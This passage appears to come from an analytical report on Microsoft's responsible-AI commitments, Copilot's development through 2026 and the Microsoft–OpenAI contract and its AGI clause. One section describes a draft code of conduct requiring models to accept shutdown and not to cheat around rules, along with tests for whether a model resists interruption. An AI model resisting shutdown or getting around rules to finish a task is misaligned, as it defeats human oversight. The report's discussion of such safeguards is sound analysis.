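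In March 2026 Nadella merged the consumer and business Copilot teams and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the product's design, leaving Suleyman in charge of the models. Kahn wrote that Microsoft had stripped Suleyman of the consumer products. Microsoft disputed the word "stripped" and said he had taken an active part in the reorganisation.

### Fried's interview with Sarah Bird

Fried interviewed Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, at the Axios AI+ Summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. Bird said that customers are demanding responsible development (Axios, *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says*, 2025). They also discussed AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and advertising in chatbots that are good at persuasion. Axios (2025) reported that other speakers that day worried about cybersecurity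 and about AI becoming dangerously autonomous.

Bird's statement about customers describes the market and doesn't commit Microsoft to anything, but it does identify a commercial reason for the company to act responsibly. Her argument is most convincing for large businesses, which have lawyers and security staff who read contracts. Microsoft had already found that it could charge these businesses for a chatbot that kept their data confidential. Recall also fits her argument, although the pressure there came more from security researchers than from buyers.

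Customer demand protects people less in companionship and advertising, the two other areas that Fried and Bird discussed. A lonely user may prefer the companion that does the most to keep the conversation going, so demand can reward behaviour that a responsible developer ought to limit. Advertising adds a second customer, the advertiser, as Fried later described to el Kaliouby. A rule about what Copilot may do with an intimate conversation would protect users more than market pressure does, and outsiders could check whether Microsoft followed it.

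### The written commitments

Microsoft's formal promises on Responsible AI come mainly from Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. In May 2023 she wrote that the company would hire more people for this work. She also described a Responsible AI Council under Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Microsoft's list of posts includes a progress update she published that October, before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The council gives senior people responsibility, which is useful when a product needs to be stopped. But Smith and Scott also have a strong interest in shipping products, and Scott had defended Bing Chat by saying that no laboratory could have discovered its behaviour.

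Microsoft describes the programme in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and announced the 2025 edition on 20 June that year. Anyone can check whether Microsoft keeps its commitment to publish the report. Like any self-assessment, the report is limited as evidence of safety, because Microsoft chooses what to measure. A company can also follow every step of its review process and still announce a product like Recall.

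A planning document for Scout, an always-on personal agent, leaked in 2026 and included a reference to making people "addicted". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering emails or booking travel, and an always-on agent keeps working between requests. Nadella denied that Microsoft wanted to make people addicted to AI (Okemwa, *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to "make people addicted" to AI*, Windows Central, 6 June 2026).

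The document shows that somebody planning the product used that word, but not that Nadella approved of the aim, and product teams often say "addictive" when they mean that people like something. Still, his denial is a statement of attitude, and Microsoft had a motive for wanting heavy use. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the consumer Copilot had been stuck at about 20 million weekly users while ChatGPT grew towards 900 million. The targets Microsoft sets for the Scout team would be better evidence than either the leak or the denial, because a team that must increase the hours people spend with an agent has a reason to make it hard to stop using, whatever Nadella says in public.

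Nadella had been cautious about the security of such agents. OpenClaw, a free program from the independent developer Peter Steinberger, can turn any AI model into an always-on agent, but it needs access to its user's passwords, data and payment details. Nadella said in March 2026 that he could not release it, because people would think Microsoft was "launching a virus". He asked the Copilot team for a version secure enough for businesses. After Recall, Microsoft evidently knew what critics would say about security. The Scout document raised a separate problem, that people might use even a secure agent too much.

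In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, with rules based on Suleyman's slogan. THE Journal, a magazine about technology in education, described it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down. If it can complete a task only by getting around a rule, it must fail the task.

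These rules are much easier to check than anything Suleyman told Axios. A tester can give a model a task it cannot complete within its permissions and see whether it stops or cheats, or interrupt it halfway and see whether it resists. But Microsoft had not yet used the code to train any model when it published the draft. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code was therefore not evidence of how Microsoft's models behaved in 2026, and the company could still weaken the rules before they took effect.

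### Copilot in late 2026

Copilot had 20 million paying business users in May 2026, and a quarter of them had joined since January. Althoff said adoption was speeding up. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, told Kahn that more customers were seeing Copilot's value but that the total would still disappoint investors. Infinity Compliance's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* quotes research showing that some existing subscribers increasingly preferred other products, such as Google's Gemini, in the second half of 2025.

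The biggest change was in Copilot's models. By early 2025, Anthropic's Claude had overtaken OpenAI's models for many complex business tasks. Microsoft later added Claude to Copilot and used it to build Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks. Infinity Compliance credits Axios with a report that Microsoft was also considering a version of DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

In *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, Bishop (2026) reported for GeekWire that Microsoft had introduced a single Copilot app on 25 September 2026. The app combined coding tools, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft was also charging more of its customers by usage, because a flat fee of $30 works badly when an agent runs for hours on a model that Microsoft must pay another company to use. It was moving to a licence with a limited allowance and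 extra charges beyond it. Delevska had identified the root of this problem in 2023, when she compared the monthly price with the hourly cost of computing.

By 17 November Microsoft had made Home, the app's main screen, generally available and had begun giving early-access customers Autopilot, its always-on agent. The Auto setting chooses a model for each task and sets how much computing to use, based on quality, speed and cost. Employees can instead pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves if their employer allows it. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026), the executive who had introduced the Office assistant three and a half years earlier, wrote that "no single lab is the best at everything."

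This arrangement makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but it complicates the promises about responsible AI. Microsoft wrote the draft code of conduct for its own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic train theirs under their own rules. Microsoft can filter those models' output and restrict which files and programs they can reach. It cannot train them to accept shutdown or to fail a task honestly, so for much of Copilot's work, compliance with those parts of the code would depend on its suppliers.

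## The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and its renegotiation

Copilot's reliance on other companies' models goes back to an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 22 July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI moved its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft also became the "preferred partner" for selling what OpenAI invented, according to their joint announcement (Microsoft, 2019).

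### The original bargain

OpenAI needed money for computing. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the obvious way to get it but would change the company's focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. The term "pre-AGI" suggested that Microsoft would have rights to what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not to AGI itself.

Microsoft's main worry was Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of betting on OpenAI. GeekWire found these exchanges in exhibits from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record.

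The investment also gave Microsoft a veto over major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. OpenAI had capped investors' returns to protect its non-profit mission, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the cap was too high to be "terribly constraining". By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

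The companies also shared revenue, which neither 2019 announcement mentioned. By 2025 OpenAI was paying Microsoft a reported 20 percent of its revenue, while Microsoft paid OpenAI part of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models on Azure.

When the 2019 contract became public, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to an OpenAI statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licences would not cover it. The board, which governed a charity, could therefore deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the company's most valuable technology with a single vote.

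The companies later added a financial test. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about their 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system might outperform people at most work and still earn too little to meet this test, for instance because competitors sold something just as good.

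### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The headline of Axios' *Microsoft is a key investor in OpenAI* (2023) described Microsoft as "blindsided", and the court documents support that description. Mira Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

Three days later, Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) reported Nadella's announcement that the two men would lead a new research unit at Microsoft. It also noted that Nadella had recommitted to OpenAI. That commitment outlasted the hiring plan, because OpenAI reinstated Altman the next day and the unit never opened. Nadella later testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that he had feared losing OpenAI's staff to a competitor.

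Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith discussed candidates for the new board with Altman, according to text messages that GeekWire later found and reporters could not see at the time. When Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, Nadella replied "No". Microsoft was therefore helping to vet the people who would decide whether to declare AGI, and it had more to lose from that declaration than any other company.

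### The talks of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit structure with a more conventional company that could raise far more money. Microsoft could veto the change, so OpenAI needed its agreement. Axios' stories on the talks have no byline, and none mentions Axios' own deal with OpenAI.

On 17 June, Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* described negotiations that had already gone on for months. The companies confirmed only that they were still talking and were optimistic. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. The Information reported that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up its rights to future profits in exchange for a stake of roughly 33 percent, citing one person who had spoken to OpenAI executives. Axios' own unnamed sources, close to both companies, were hopeful about a deal.

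The immediate dispute was over Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI reportedly planned to buy. The 2023 contract entitled Microsoft to the technology of any company OpenAI acquired, even though Microsoft's GitHub sold a competing product. Axios rightly treated this as a side issue and gave more weight to the restructuring, how much computing OpenAI would buy from Microsoft, and the AGI condition, which it called a "trigger". The Windsurf purchase later fell through.

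Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists*, published on 31 July, reported that Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's claim on its profits converted into an ordinary stake, more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, and the right to sell its services through clouds such as Amazon's. OpenAI also needed to complete its restructuring by the end of the year, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could otherwise reduce the billions it had promised.

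Nobody at either company would discuss the talks on the record, so the list relied on sources Axios did not name. They said reports of a frayed relationship were overblown, which is what both companies would have wanted investors to hear. Axios also quoted Kash Rangan, a Goldman Sachs analyst, who thought the partnership had "more legs" than people believed. Court filings later showed that Goldman Sachs advised OpenAI on its valuation in the negotiations. The bank's role makes Rangan less independent than he appeared, although banks are supposed to keep their analysts apart from their dealmakers, and Axios may not have known Goldman was involved.

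On 11 September the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in a three-sentence joint statement that disclosed no terms (OpenAI, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI and Microsoft reach tentative deal to revise partnership* (2025) therefore relied on unnamed sources for what each side had obtained. They said both companies had got enough to go ahead, and that Microsoft had sought secure access while OpenAI had sought freedom to restructure and use other cloud providers. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said on the record that the non-profit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

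### The agreement of October 2025

The companies signed the final agreement on 28 October. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion and made up roughly 27 percent of the new company, counting every security that could be converted into shares. These figures imply a value of about $500 billion for all of OpenAI, with a range of about $491 billion to $509 billion because the companies rounded the percentage.

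That was far above the banks' estimates. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, had valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs had valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation would have suited Microsoft, because its claim on OpenAI's profits would then have converted into a larger percentage of the company. The memorandum had set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, close to the figure in The Information's report, and new investment then diluted it to 27 percent.

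OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not specify.

Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end sooner, when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies' definition of research excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the code for running and fine-tuning it, so Microsoft kept its rights to those. It got no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

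OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing contracts before other providers could. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon Web Services.

The agreement also let Microsoft develop AGI alone or with other partners, which the old contract had barred until 2030, according to The Decoder. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this work before AGI was declared, it had to stay within computing limits well above what developers used for the leading models at the time. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team nine days later.

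Axios' summer stories had anticipated much of this. Microsoft kept its access, and OpenAI got its restructuring and more choice of suppliers. But the stories contained no hint of an expert panel, and the July list of Microsoft's wishes included only access, not the freedom to pursue AGI independently.

Axios' 29 October explainer, *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft*, correctly reported the stake, the Azure purchase and the new panel to check AGI declarations. It called the panel an "independent board", which could be confusing because OpenAI's own board had previously made the decision. It gave 2032 as the date for "key" intellectual property but omitted the earlier cutoff for research.

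Axios's larger omission was that several of Microsoft's commercial rights would last only until AGI: its exclusive licence, its position as the only cloud through which developers could connect their software to OpenAI's models, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. A reader could conclude that AGI had become a minor matter in the contract, when a verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its claim to a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

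### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud would be the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that Microsoft's exclusive licence, the revenue share and the definition of AGI had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue.

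Those assurances held for two months, until the companies amended the agreement on 27 April. The table compares the amended terms, taken from Microsoft's published summary, with the October terms.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
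| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Selling through other clouds | Some products only | All products, though new ones normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's right to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. The next day, Amazon said it would offer OpenAI's models to its customers. Its cloud chief told Bloomberg in *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) that customers had wanted this "for a really long time". OpenAI had now obtained the last item on the wish list that Axios published the previous July.

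The payments also no longer depend on when AGI arrives, which had been a risk for both companies. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying as soon as the panel verified AGI, but without a verified declaration the payments had no end date. They now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies have not disclosed the size of the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which company did better.

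Field (2026) concluded in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that the AGI clause and the panel were gone. Willison compared the companies' successive wordings and also read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the clause. They are clearly right about the payments and the main licence. Their conclusion is less certain for the right to research methods, because that right depended on AGI in October and the April summary does not mention it.

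Axios' same-day story, *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins*, covered the end of exclusivity, the cap and the effect on OpenAI's planned stock market listing, but did not mention AGI. A fuller Axios story the next day, *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026), reported that the amendment "kills the AGI trigger", which it described as a clause making Microsoft's intellectual property rights depend on OpenAI declaring AGI.

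That description fits the contract before October 2025 better than the one the companies had just amended. Microsoft had already secured rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI, as Axios had reported in its October explainer. The April amendment removed AGI's effect on exclusivity and the revenue share. Axios also stated as fact that Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's research, which goes further than the published summary. It cited only one unnamed source, for the minor claim that Google was studying the new terms. Both stories ran in the 28 April edition of Axios AI+, introduced by "Mady", evidently Fried's colleague Madison Mills.

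The looser contract did not quickly separate the companies' finances. The estimate in the title of Corden's August 2026 article, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, came from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. Microsoft then disclosed that its agreements with OpenAI had brought in about $10 billion in one quarter, almost 11 percent of its total revenue, though the breakdown of that sum remained unclear (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency in AI as a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). Gates had argued for much the same thing in 2019.

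### AGI as a commercial term and as a safeguard

Axios covered the AGI condition almost entirely as a business problem. In June and July 2025 it described the condition as an obstacle to Microsoft's access, and in April 2026 as a "controversial provision" that both companies found too vague. Axios did not explain in these stories why a charity would have wanted the condition. OpenAI's stated aim in 2019 was for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence left the non-profit's board free to decide who could use it.

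There are good reasons for the commercial reading. The condition limited what one investor could do with a dangerous system, but did not require OpenAI to test the system or delay its release. OpenAI stood to gain financially by declaring AGI, which made its board a doubtful judge. The reported $100 billion test had more to do with investors' returns than with what a machine could do. Replacing the board's sole judgment with an outside panel was arguably an improvement, provided the panel was well designed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. Axios presented the panel as a check on OpenAI without raising either question.

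Axios gave governance more attention when it covered the restructuring. Its October explainer warned that the new non-profit would have "fewer guardrails" for keeping the company to its mission, and that its main power would be to appoint and remove the company's directors. It quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, who said the non-profit was at the "beck and call" of the business it was supposed to control. But Axios did not connect these concerns to the AGI condition, although the same agreement had just ended the board's power to decide alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

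In April the companies also dropped the outside check, at least from their published terms, and Axios listed the change among the things each side had wanted. Field noted that, as a result, OpenAI may never have to announce that it has built AGI.
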